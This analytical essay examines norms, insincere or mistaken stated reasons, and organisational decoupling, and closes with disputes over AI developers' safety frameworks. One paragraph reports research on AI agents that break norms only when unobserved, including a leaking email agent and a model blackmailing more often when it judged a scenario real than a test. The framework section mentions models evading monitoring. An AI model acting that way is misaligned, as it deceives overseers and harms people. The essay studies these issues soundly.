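In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood disagree with accounts that define norms in terms of behaviour. They hold that a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members have the matching normative attitudes and a significant proportion know that the others have them. For a norm against dumping solvent, these attitudes include believing that people must not dump it and being disposed to blame those who do. On this account, a norm can exist even if most people break it, and its function is to make members accountable to one another.

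The accounts differ when people misjudge each other. Suppose all 100 owners privately think the fuss about solvent is silly, but each believes the rest are serious about it and, to look respectable, scolds anyone who dumps. On Leibo and colleagues' account, the owners have a norm because the pattern of disapproval is real. They can have one on Bicchieri's account too. On the account in *Explaining Norms*, they don't, because hardly anyone holds the attitude, and they are all mistaken in thinking the group has such a norm.

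Anyone who only wants to know whether the paint-maker will dump this week can count the scoldings and ignore the owners' private opinions. But those opinions affect how long the pattern will last. The scolding would probably end within days if a secret ballot showed that nobody cared, and would probably grow stronger if the ballot showed that everyone did.

Even *Explaining Norms* doesn't require the paint-maker herself to believe that dumping is wrong. If most of the other owners believe it is and know that they agree, the group has the norm, and they can hold her to account under it.

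Internalised norms can also conflict with accepted ones. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. On his account, people accept a norm when they are prepared to stand by it in discussion about what to do, and when this tends to guide them. A person in the grip of a norm is moved by it without endorsing it in that way. Gibbard illustrated this with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage, many visibly distressed. Gibbard thought that they accepted a norm against hurting the victim but were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation.

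This limits what a public justification can show. The participants could have sincerely defended the norm against hurting people, and a listener who used that defence to predict their conduct would have been wrong about most of them. Conversely, after twenty years under a strict inspector, the paint-maker may feel uneasy whenever she reaches for the valve, even while she argues that the law is foolish.

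### When nobody is watching

The main argument for internalisation is that enforcement fails when nobody is watching. Suppose that treating a tank of solvent costs the paint-maker £2,000, and that the fine for dumping it is £50,000. If she cares only about money, she will treat the solvent when the expected fine is higher than the cost of treatment:

probability of detection × £50,000 > £2,000

She therefore treats it if the chance of detection is above 4%. At 10% the expected fine is £5,000, and at 1% it is only £500. The government could make up for rare inspections by raising the fine to £300,000, which would make the expected fine £3,000 at a 1% chance. But if her company would go bankrupt after losing £150,000, and the court can't take her other property, her expected loss is only £1,500. Enforcement can therefore fail even when there is some risk of detection, and no fine is large enough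 to deter her when there is none.

A moderate dislike of dumping would help, because it adds to the expected fine. If she would pay £1,600 to avoid doing something she thinks wrong, even a 1% chance of a £50,000 fine brings the total cost of dumping to £2,100, just enough to make treatment cheaper. People do seem to have such scruples. In the die-rolling experiment by Shalvi and colleagues, for instance, participants did not all report a six, even though nobody could catch them lying.

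The argument also applies to inspectors, since an inspector whom nobody checks may take a bribe. The government can send a second inspector to check the first, but then somebody has to check the second. Most enforcement systems probably rely at some point on people who do their jobs unobserved.

A disposition that matters only when nobody is watching is hard to certify. If a paint-maker promises to treat her solvent even without inspections, an inspector who visits to check removes the condition the promise is about. A hidden sensor helps somewhat, because it could refute the promise by showing that she dumps solvent at night. But if the water is clean, the result counts in her favour only to the extent that she didn't suspect a sensor.

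This reply is about evidence, so it shows only that outsiders should be slow to rely on internalisation, not that internalisation is rare or useless. Good character can be worthwhile even when outsiders can't be certain who has it. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition to keep agreements can benefit the person who has it, provided that others can recognise it better than chance and refuse to deal with people who lack it. Suppose a careful customer offers a contract that is worth £100,000 to an owner who treats her solvent and £130,000 to one who secretly dumps it. If the customer correctly trusts 80% of conscientious owners and wrongly trusts 50% of the others, conscientious owners can expect £80,000 and the others £65,000. If the customer wrongly trusts 70% of the others, their expected gain rises to £91,000, and dumping becomes more profitable.

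Two papers make the reply about certification for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that training by reward can teach a norm only as a price to be weighed against gains, and *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument. An email agent that leaks private messages only where training would miss it incurs no more penalties than one that never leaks, and it may earn more reward if a leak is the only way to close a deal. Baum and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour can't certify what an agent does when it would not be caught. They cite a study of Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4, which used blackmail in 55.1% of simulated runs when it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. Later models reportedly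 score zero, but on this argument that result covers only situations where a breach would be noticed. For norms that no gain should outweigh, Baum and colleagues recommend making violations impossible, for example by denying the agent access to a file. The papers share a lead author, so neither independently supports the other. Their argument concerns models, not companies, though Baum and colleagues remark that societies have handled companies by setting up compliance functions independent of the profit motive and, for some conduct, by removing options through licensing.

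### What an organisation could internalise

A company or a government can't feel uneasy about breaking a norm, so internalisation must mean something else for it. The American international lawyer Harold Koh proposed a meaning for states in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997). In his account, governments, courts and private groups interact over a disputed act and produce an interpretation of the rule, which a state then builds into its own institutions. After enough repetitions, obedience becomes routine. Koh distinguished social internalisation, in which the public comes to regard the norm as legitimate, from political internalisation, in which leaders adopt it as policy, and legal internalisation, in which it enters domestic law.

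A dispute over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits this account. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading of the treaty, which would have allowed more testing of space-based missile defences. Many senators objected, and Congress restricted money for tests that the traditional reading did not allow. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading. Congress had held the government to the stricter reading without persuading the officials who preferred the broader one. But the restriction lasted only as long as the political support for it, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty.

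Staff beliefs are the most natural place to look for internalisation in a company. If 90 of the paint factory's 100 employees think dumping is wrong, some of them may refuse to do it or report it to a newspaper. But their beliefs may have little effect if the night manager controls the valve and earns a bonus for keeping costs down. Staff also leave, and their replacements may think differently.

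An observer also cannot work out a company's position by counting its members' opinions. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this problem in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three directors agree to treat a new solvent only if it is toxic and can reach the river.

| | Is it toxic? | Can it reach the river? | Should the company treat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
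| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on treatment, the company dumps the solvent. If they vote on the two factual questions and apply their agreed rule to the results, the company treats it. Their beliefs are the same in both cases, so what the company does depends on its decision procedure.

A procedure can therefore make people follow a norm that few of them would defend. The factory might require a signed laboratory result before anyone opens the valve, and a night manager with no opinion about the river might follow the procedure for years. But staff can also learn to sign the form without running the test. This would be decoupling, a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice.

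Requirements for budgets and veto powers are harder to meet only on paper. The company could pay for treatment from a fund that the production manager can't draw on, and give an environmental officer the only key to the valve. If only the board can dismiss her, she can stop a profitable discharge even when no inspector is nearby. In that respect the arrangement constrains the company as a conscience would constrain an individual, even if she took the job for the salary.

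The board could still dismiss her or cut the fund, so the arrangement binds the night manager more firmly than it binds the directors. The directors could make it harder to undo by writing her powers into a contract with a lender or into the conditions of the factory's licence, but then the lender or regulator would be helping to enforce the norm. If the directors keep her powers only because the lender insists, the company may treat every tank of solvent without having internalised the norm. It would be better evidence of internalisation if they had kept paying for treatment and backed her vetoes through several unprofitable years, before any lender or regulator asked them to.

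## When stated reasons are not the real ones, and how to tell

A paint company may say that it treats its solvent to protect the river when it does so only because a lender insists. The directors may know that this reason is false, or they may believe it without ever having asked themselves what they would do if the lender didn't insist. Or they may have been sincere when they adopted the policy, but the night shift never followed it. The directors' emails might expose a lie, but they would be little help in detecting an honest mistake, and a water sample would be better evidence of whether the night shift follows the policy.

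### Pretext

A speaker who offers a pretext knows that he acted for a different reason, but the facts he cites can still be true. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes police in Washington, D.C., stopped a truck whose driver had turned without signalling and driven off fast, and they saw crack cocaine inside. The defendants argued that the officers had used the traffic offences as a pretext to look for drugs. Checking whether the driver had signalled could not settle this. The defendants cited the police department's rules, which let plainclothes officers in unmarked cars enforce traffic law only when an offence immediately threatened somebody's safety. Officers who were supposed to ignore a missing signal probably had another reason for acting on this one. The US Supreme Court held that their motive did not matter, because the traffic offences gave them legal grounds for the stop.

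Having an unstated reason does not make the stated one a pretext. A mayor who says he closed a street to lorries to protect schoolchildren may care about them and also about the value of his own house there. If he would have closed it even without a school there, the children start to look like a pretext. But he might also have closed it for their sake alone if he had lived elsewhere. To rule that out, we would need to know what he did about a street with a school where he didn't own a house.

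### Sincere explanations that are wrong

People who rationalise believe the reason they give, but something else led them to act. Philosophers and psychologists also speak of confabulation, which *Stranger than Fiction* describes as answering a question without knowing the answer and without meaning to deceive.

The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

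In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected word doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

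Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, rather than by recalling what did. If so, an outsider should be able to explain a response about as well as the person who gave it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and judge her. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers then estimated how much each detail had affected their judgements. For judgements of intelligence, their estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Observers who had never seen the file made nearly the same estimates, so they too were accurate about intelligence and inaccurate about liking.

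On this theory, a sincere speaker draws on a stock of plausible reasons that she shares with her listeners, much like Mills's vocabularies of motive. A minister's honest explanation would then be good evidence of what her society counts as a reason for such a decision, but poor evidence of why she made it. Knowing that she was sincere would not help anyone predict what she will do next.

The studies are weaker than their fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations where people would be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Each correlation in the job-applicant study also compared only five details, so one unusual result could change it a lot. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical objection that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper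 who says she chose a pair because it seemed the finest may be describing her decision correctly, even if it seemed the finest only because she looked at it last.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even counting those who claimed afterwards to have noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Some justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked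 a blonde. Participants' explanations after a swap were as confident, detailed and emotional as those they gave for real choices.

Later experimenters fooled fewer people with this method, which they call choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 107 of 264 swaps, or about 41%. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, where researchers secretly altered people's answers to a questionnaire, participants corrected 61% of the changes.

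People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran the experiment on a computer while measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs. With colour photographs of varied scenes, participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Giving those reasons was closer to a polite pretext than to a failure of self-knowledge.

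With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original design, participants later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps. They may not have noticed the rest, or they may have noticed and forgotten. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews after his experiment ruled out reluctance to speak up. Grassi and colleagues concede that their results may not fully apply to a card trick performed face to face. The original 13% is probably lower than the true share of people who noticed, but nobody knows by how much.

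More recent work suggests that people can know quite a lot about their own reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between hypothetical homes to rent, each with nine features such as size and nearby traffic. The researchers inferred from the choices how much weight each person had given each feature, and compared this with what the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. About half of these participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. For choices between films the average was 0.57. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, estimated the weights clearly less well than the person who had made the choices. A group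 of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the home studies.

The results differ from those of the earlier studies partly because the researchers asked about different things. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, then asked about features that were in front of them, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that no shopper would think of. An official who scores bids against a published list of criteria can probably report which ones mattered to her, but perhaps not whether reading a bid last made her favour it. A press officer explaining a decision that other people made is in a worse position still, since he has no reasoning of his own to introspect about.

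### Policies without practice, and practice without results

Policy and practice can decouple even if nobody in the organisation is lying or mistaken about their own motives. In the standard account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. A school with certified teachers, official grades and a curriculum looks like a school, so it gets public money and parents' trust.

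Such rules often get in the way of the work or conflict with each other. A teacher who followed every line of the curriculum might have to move on without the children who had fallen behind. The school works less well if it enforces the rules strictly, but loses support if it openly drops them. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations avoid this choice by keeping the official structure while letting staff use their own judgement, and by not inspecting the results closely. Everyone assumes in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs. A head teacher who assures parents that the school follows the curriculum may believe it, because she has never had a reason to sit in on the lessons.

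Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished two gaps that outsiders often confuse. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the rule, but doing so has little to do with the stated goal. Suppose a clothing company promises annual safety inspections at its suppliers' factories. If it never sends inspectors, that is policy–practice decoupling. If inspectors arrive every year, count the fire extinguishers and leave without trying the emergency exits, the company has kept its promise, but the workers may be no safer. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling has become more common because outside monitoring makes it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out.

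In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi was certified under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but that does not explain why the workers could not get out. A buyer who checked only whether the factory was certified would have been reassured despite the blocked exits.

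Travel bills and inspection reports can show whether a company sent inspectors. To find out whether the inspections achieve anything, a researcher would have to compare injuries in inspected factories with those in similar uninspected ones.

### How American courts test a reason

Judges cannot observe motives directly, so they have developed several ways of handling a stated reason that looks doubtful. The simplest is to hold the speaker to it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). A utility holding company, the Federal Water Service Corporation, needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise. While the SEC was reviewing the plans, the company's managers bought preferred shares that they expected to exchange for shares in the reorganised company. The SEC found no fraud but refused to let them exchange those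 shares on the same terms as other investors, relying on earlier court decisions about the duties of people who manage property for others.

The Court found that those decisions did not forbid the purchases. The government's lawyers also argued that the Commission's experience with reorganisations justified the order. The Court refused to uphold the order on that basis because the Commission's own written opinion showed that it had not acted for that reason. The Court also held it irrelevant that the Commission might have made findings that would have supported the order.

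This rule stops an agency's lawyers from searching for a better reason after the decision, much as the die-rolling experimenters limited excuses by allowing only one roll, but it does not test whether the agency's stated reason is sincere. The agency can also decide again. When the case returned in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time upheld the order. Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that the Court was now sustaining the same order it had struck down.

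In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a reason that would have been good enough if the judges had believed it. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask every household in the 2020 census about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. A majority held that neither the Constitution nor the Census Act prevented him from asking. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court thought his rationale was reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived.

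The sequence of events decided the case. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the citizenship question since soon after taking office in early 2017, months before anyone mentioned voting rights as the reason. His staff looked for an agency that would request the data, trying the Justice Department, which at first declined, and then the Department of Homeland Security. Ross then spoke to the Attorney General, and the Justice Department sent its request in December 2017. According to the opinion excerpted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), the Commerce Department had gone to great lengths to obtain a request that Ross presented as routine.

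Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that officials come to office with policies in mind and often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but he rejected a sole stated reason that seemed to explain nothing. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes him as writing that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions", or judicial review would become "an empty ritual". Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. His objection has some merit, because opponents of almost any policy can find an official who wanted it before its formal justification was prepared.

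The Court did not decide what Ross's real reason was. Other evidence of it emerged only after the judges had heard the case. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Census case*, the files of a dead Republican strategist, Thomas Hofeller, included an unpublished 2015 analysis concluding that a citizenship question would help Republicans redraw electoral districts. They also included a 2017 document with a paragraph that appeared word for word in the Justice Department's letter. The government could have tried again with a new reason, as the SEC had done, but it abandoned the citizenship question two weeks after the ruling.

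Juries in discrimination cases have to decide the real reason for a decision. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the company had dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor with 40 years' service, saying he had kept poor attendance records for his staff. Reeves showed that the time clock often failed to register workers who had arrived on time, and a company manager admitted that supervisors would then write in the starting time by hand. Reeves also testified that this manager had told him he was "too damn old" for the job, and a younger supervisor said the manager treated Reeves noticeably worse. The jury found for Reeves, but an appeals court overturned its verdict.

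The Supreme Court unanimously restored the verdict. It held that once an employee has made a basic case of discrimination, a jury that finds the employer's explanation false may infer that the employer was hiding discrimination. The jury does not have to draw that inference, because an employer may lie for other reasons, for example to hide that the owner wanted the job for his nephew.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the Court left this to the jury. Suppose that 80% of employers who dismiss someone for being old give a false reason, compared with 20% of those who dismiss someone for anything else. A false reason would then multiply the odds of age discrimination by 4. If the other evidence put the probability of age discrimination at 0.30, the false reason would raise it to about 0.63, which is enough in a civil trial, but a starting probability of 0.10 would rise to only about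 0.31.

### Companies that comply or explain

Courts examine a few disputed reasons closely. Listed companies provide a much larger sample, because many countries require them either to follow a code of good governance or to explain publicly why they have not. Britain adopted this "comply or explain" approach after a 1992 report by a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury. The British code recommends, for example, that the chair of the board should not also be chief executive.

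*Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, examines 245 non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the corporate governance code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that could have come from any firm. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that companies across the European Union did not adequately explain more than 60% of their departures from recommendations.

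A standard explanation does not prove a pretext. A company may have an excellent reason for its unusual board and a lawyer who prefers to reveal as little as possible. But "the board believes that the current arrangement serves shareholders best" would be equally true of a well-run family firm and of a firm whose chief executive nobody dares to challenge, so it doesn't help investors tell the two apart. If the company instead says that its founder will hold both posts until a named successor arrives in May, investors can check in June whether that happened.

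David Seidl, Paul Sanderson and John Roberts (2013) sorted 715 departures from the codes by 257 British and German companies. Some companies only disclosed the departure or described what they did instead. Others cited circumstances such as small size, an exception defence in the sense used for governments. A third group argued that the recommendation itself was inefficient or mistaken, which comes close to repudiating it. The system allows companies to object in this way, so a company that thinks a rule is foolish has less need to invent an exception.

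Investors did not always read the reasons closely. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li (2006) found signs that shareholders in large British companies tolerated departures from the code as long as the share price did well. A company with rising profits therefore has little reason to write a careful explanation. Arcot and Bruno, also studying the British market, found that companies that departed from the code for good reasons performed especially well, even compared with those that complied fully. Successful companies may find good reasons easier to write, but the result is still a reason not to treat every departure as misconduct or every claim of compliance as evidence of good management.

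### Governments that sign human rights treaties

A government that ratifies a treaty against torture publicly commits to a norm that it can break in secret. Oona Hathaway, in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), compared ratification with conduct in 166 countries over nearly 40 years, covering torture, genocide, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political equality. Governments that had ratified did not generally behave better than similar governments that had not, and in some comparisons they behaved worse. She suggested that, because monitoring is weak, ratifying lets a government express support for a norm without giving up much, and that this may even relieve the pressure to change.

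In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui used the term decoupling for the gap between governments' commitments in human rights treaties and their conduct. Using data on government repression from 1976 to 1999, they found that ratifying these treaties often brought no improvement and sometimes coincided with more abuse. But governments in countries with more links to international non-governmental organisations tended to improve. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the paradox of empty promises, because campaigners could still hold governments to a treaty they had signed for show.

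Beth Simmons replied in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that averaging across countries hid where treaties work. Citizens of a stable dictatorship can't use a treaty because judges and newspapers obey the government, and citizens of a stable democracy seldom need one. She expected the largest effects in countries between the two, where people have a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success, and her results largely supported this. She also tried to correct for governments choosing whether to ratify. If a government ratifies because foreign critics have noticed its prisons getting worse, a simple comparison will make the treaty look harmful.

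Conduct is also hard to measure over time. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors have become stricter and better informed, so a country's score can stay the same while its conduct improves. Suppose a government tortures 1,000 prisoners in one year and 800 ten years later, while the share of cases that monitors discover rises from 20% to 40%. Known cases rise from 200 to 320, although torture has fallen by a fifth. When Fariss adjusted the scores for this change in monitoring, treaty ratification was associated with better conduct on average.

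Even a treaty ratified cynically can later be used against the leader who ratified it. General Augusto Pinochet's military government, which had tortured thousands of people, ratified the United Nations convention against torture for Chile in 1988. After British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998, the House of Lords ruled that he had no immunity from extradition for torture committed once Chile, Spain and Britain were all bound by the convention. Britain eventually sent him home on health grounds. His government presumably did not expect the treaty to be used this way, so the ratification is weak evidence of its intentions, but it does show that an insincere commitment can still apply after the leader who made it has left power.

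### Six questions to ask about a stated reason

These cases suggest a working test:

1. Did the actor record the reason before it acted?
2. Does the actor apply the reason to like cases?
3. Does the reason stay the same over time and in front of different audiences?
4. Does the reason ever cost the actor anything?
5. Do internal records match the reason?
6. Does the conduct hold when nobody is observing it?

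The answers can't simply be added up, because one set of emails may outweigh years of consistent press statements, and several good answers may all come from the same careful press office.

The timing of a stated reason matters relative to when the actor settled on the act, which may be long before the official decision. The Justice Department's letter came three months before Ross announced his decision, but many months after he had begun trying to add the citizenship question. Writing down criteria before seeing the options also helps prevent rationalisation, because it leaves less room to adjust them afterwards.

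Comparing similar cases helped to expose doubtful reasons in both *Whren* and *Reeves*. But no two cases are identical, so an actor can nearly always name a difference. It helps to ask in advance which differences would matter. If an employer says it dismisses any supervisor with ten unexplained errors in attendance records, others can count the errors of the supervisors it kept.

A change of reason is suspicious when the act stays the same and the speaker does not admit the change. An employer who cites attendance in the dismissal letter but a shrinking budget in court needs to explain the difference. The SEC also changed its reason and kept its order, but it did so openly, after the Court ruled that its first reason was legally wrong. A reason that stays the same can still be insincere, since a well-advised liar will avoid changing his story.

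A sincere speaker and an opportunist may behave in exactly the same way until the reason they gave rules out something they want. For example, a company may say its founder is only a temporary chief executive, which becomes inconvenient if the board wants to keep him past the promised date. If the date passes and the board finds a new justification for keeping him, investors learn more than they could have from the original statement.

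Internal records are the best evidence against a pretext, if their writers did not expect outsiders to read them. They are less useful for detecting rationalisation, because people who believe their own explanation will repeat it in private. To detect decoupling, a clothing buyer should ask for the inspectors' notes on the emergency exits before reading the board's minutes on safety. Outsiders rarely see these records without a court order, a leak or a disclosure law.

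Conduct that no one observes is the hardest to check and sometimes the most revealing. Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the United States as clean, and they passed the official emissions tests, so comparing the advertisements with the test results would have shown no discrepancy. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software detected official tests and switched on the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to uncover this by fitting portable equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

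## AI developers' defences of disputed model releases

Regulators wrote the limits that Volkswagen evaded, but the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly write their own, in documents called safety frameworks. In its framework, a developer describes how it will test models for severe risks, such as help with making a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model reaches a stated level of risk. When the developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that reports the tests, risks and safeguards. Critics can compare the two documents, and they have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own frameworks with models released between August 2025 and September 2026.

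Many of these accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that calls itself a watchdog. It campaigns against weak safety commitments and has an incentive to describe a breach as obvious, so its accusations need checking against what the companies published.

### How a company's own rule became enforceable

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised governments that they would write safety frameworks and keep to them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. No court could fine them for breaking the promise. California's governor then vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest models, and convened a group of experts to propose a different policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect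 in January 2026.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

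California lists subjects that the framework must cover, including outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company, but lets the company set its own thresholds and choose its safeguards. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results, which it can do in a system card. The company may rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

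A sentence in a company's policy therefore becomes binding in much the same way as Hart's Oxfordshire by-law, because a statute makes it unlawful for the company to break what it wrote. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity, and allows only the state's Attorney General to sue. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, which gives the state some chance of learning what internal records contain.

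SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. As worded, this exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework might avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but still owe one for not complying. A court could, however, treat an honest mistake as less severe.

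The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025. Companies that sign the Code write a safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, so the regulator sees more than the public does. The Code covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the European and Californian rules. In it, the company commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. It will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models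 in Europe need updating.

The AI Act lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the limit is $600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is about 26 minutes of that company's turnover. California may also lose its power to penalize developers, since the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws.

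### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a table

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks on its own. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was this capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

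OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists, for a High rating, the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards required. Under safeguards, OpenAI required protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and attached no condition about autonomy. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or disabling the software that monitors it. In the risk column, however, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it defined as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

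OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had recently realised this wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

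This is a reinterpretation defence that also depends on a factual claim about the model's autonomy, and OpenAI needs to be right about both. If the two are independent, a reader who gives OpenAI's reading of the rule a 50% chance of being right and its factual claim an 80% chance should give the whole defence a 40% chance.

The text gives some support to OpenAI's reading. OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific" in the heading of the last column, and the only misalignment risk in that row is paired with the autonomy condition. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as its response when a model both has long-range autonomy and rates High in an area OpenAI tracks.

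Another passage supports the critics. OpenAI lists claims it could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, including that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. It would make that claim in a report to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews releases, and would have to explain how well the evidence supported it. On OpenAI's later reading, the same claim means that no report is needed.

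Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Calvin already objected to the release, so an earlier reading is better evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, took High cyber capability to trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably". Its author could not have known which model the rule would apply to. The critics' reading therefore seems more natural, though the word "probably" shows that OpenAI did not invent the doubt.

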